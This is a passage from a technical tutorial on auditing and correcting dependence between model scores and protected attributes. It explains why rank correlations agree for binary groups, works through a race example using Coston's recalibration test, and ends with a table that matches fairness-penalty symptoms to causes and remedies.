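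Agreement among the three correlations is weaker evidence than it seems. When the attribute has two values, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are both proportional to the raw score's AUC minus 0.5, apart from ties, so they must agree. Spearman's is √1.5, or about 1.22, times Kendall's, which matches 0.33/0.27. Pearson's could have differed if a few scores had been extreme. As in the age example, none of the three detects a U-shaped relationship, but a probe or distance covariance would.

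Coston's own test recalibrates the score separately for each outcome and for race, then compares how well it predicts them. Both models failed it for race, but a score independent of race would have failed too. About 93% of the students were white, so such a score would lead to a 93% prediction of being white for everyone. That is very accurate for most students, while above-median grades are close to a coin toss. The AUC of 0.64 is better evidence that the adversarially trained score still carried some information about race.

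### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation near zero, but a gap in decisions | The scores differ in spread or shape, or a few extreme logits offset the rest | Use a sigmoid surrogate centred on the threshold, regularise more strongly, and choose λ by the decision gap |
| Small gap in training, large gap on held-out data | Overfitting, often with a small group | Regularise, balance the batches, collect more examples with known groups |
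| Equal rates at one threshold only | The score distributions cross there | Match whole distributions if the threshold may change; otherwise repeat the audit whenever it does |
| Zero correlation with age, but different rates for the youngest and oldest | U-shaped dependence | Penalise the squared term too, or the variance of the average score across ages |
| Sex and race each pass, but a combination fails | Opposite gaps cancel | Merge the attributes and use one indicator per combination |
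| Equal selection rates, but unequal error rates | An overall penalty with different base rates | Use within-label penalties if the labels are trustworthy |
| Gap closes while every group's true-positive rate falls | Levelling down | Lower λ, improve the model, or set a minimum rate for each group |
| Gap changes sign as λ rises | A signed penalty with too large a weight | Lower λ or use the absolute value |
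| Logged penalty never falls below a certain level | Noise from small batches | Use larger or stratified batches, or a running average |
| No significant gap, but few positives in one group | Too little data to detect one | Report the result as unresolved and collect more data |
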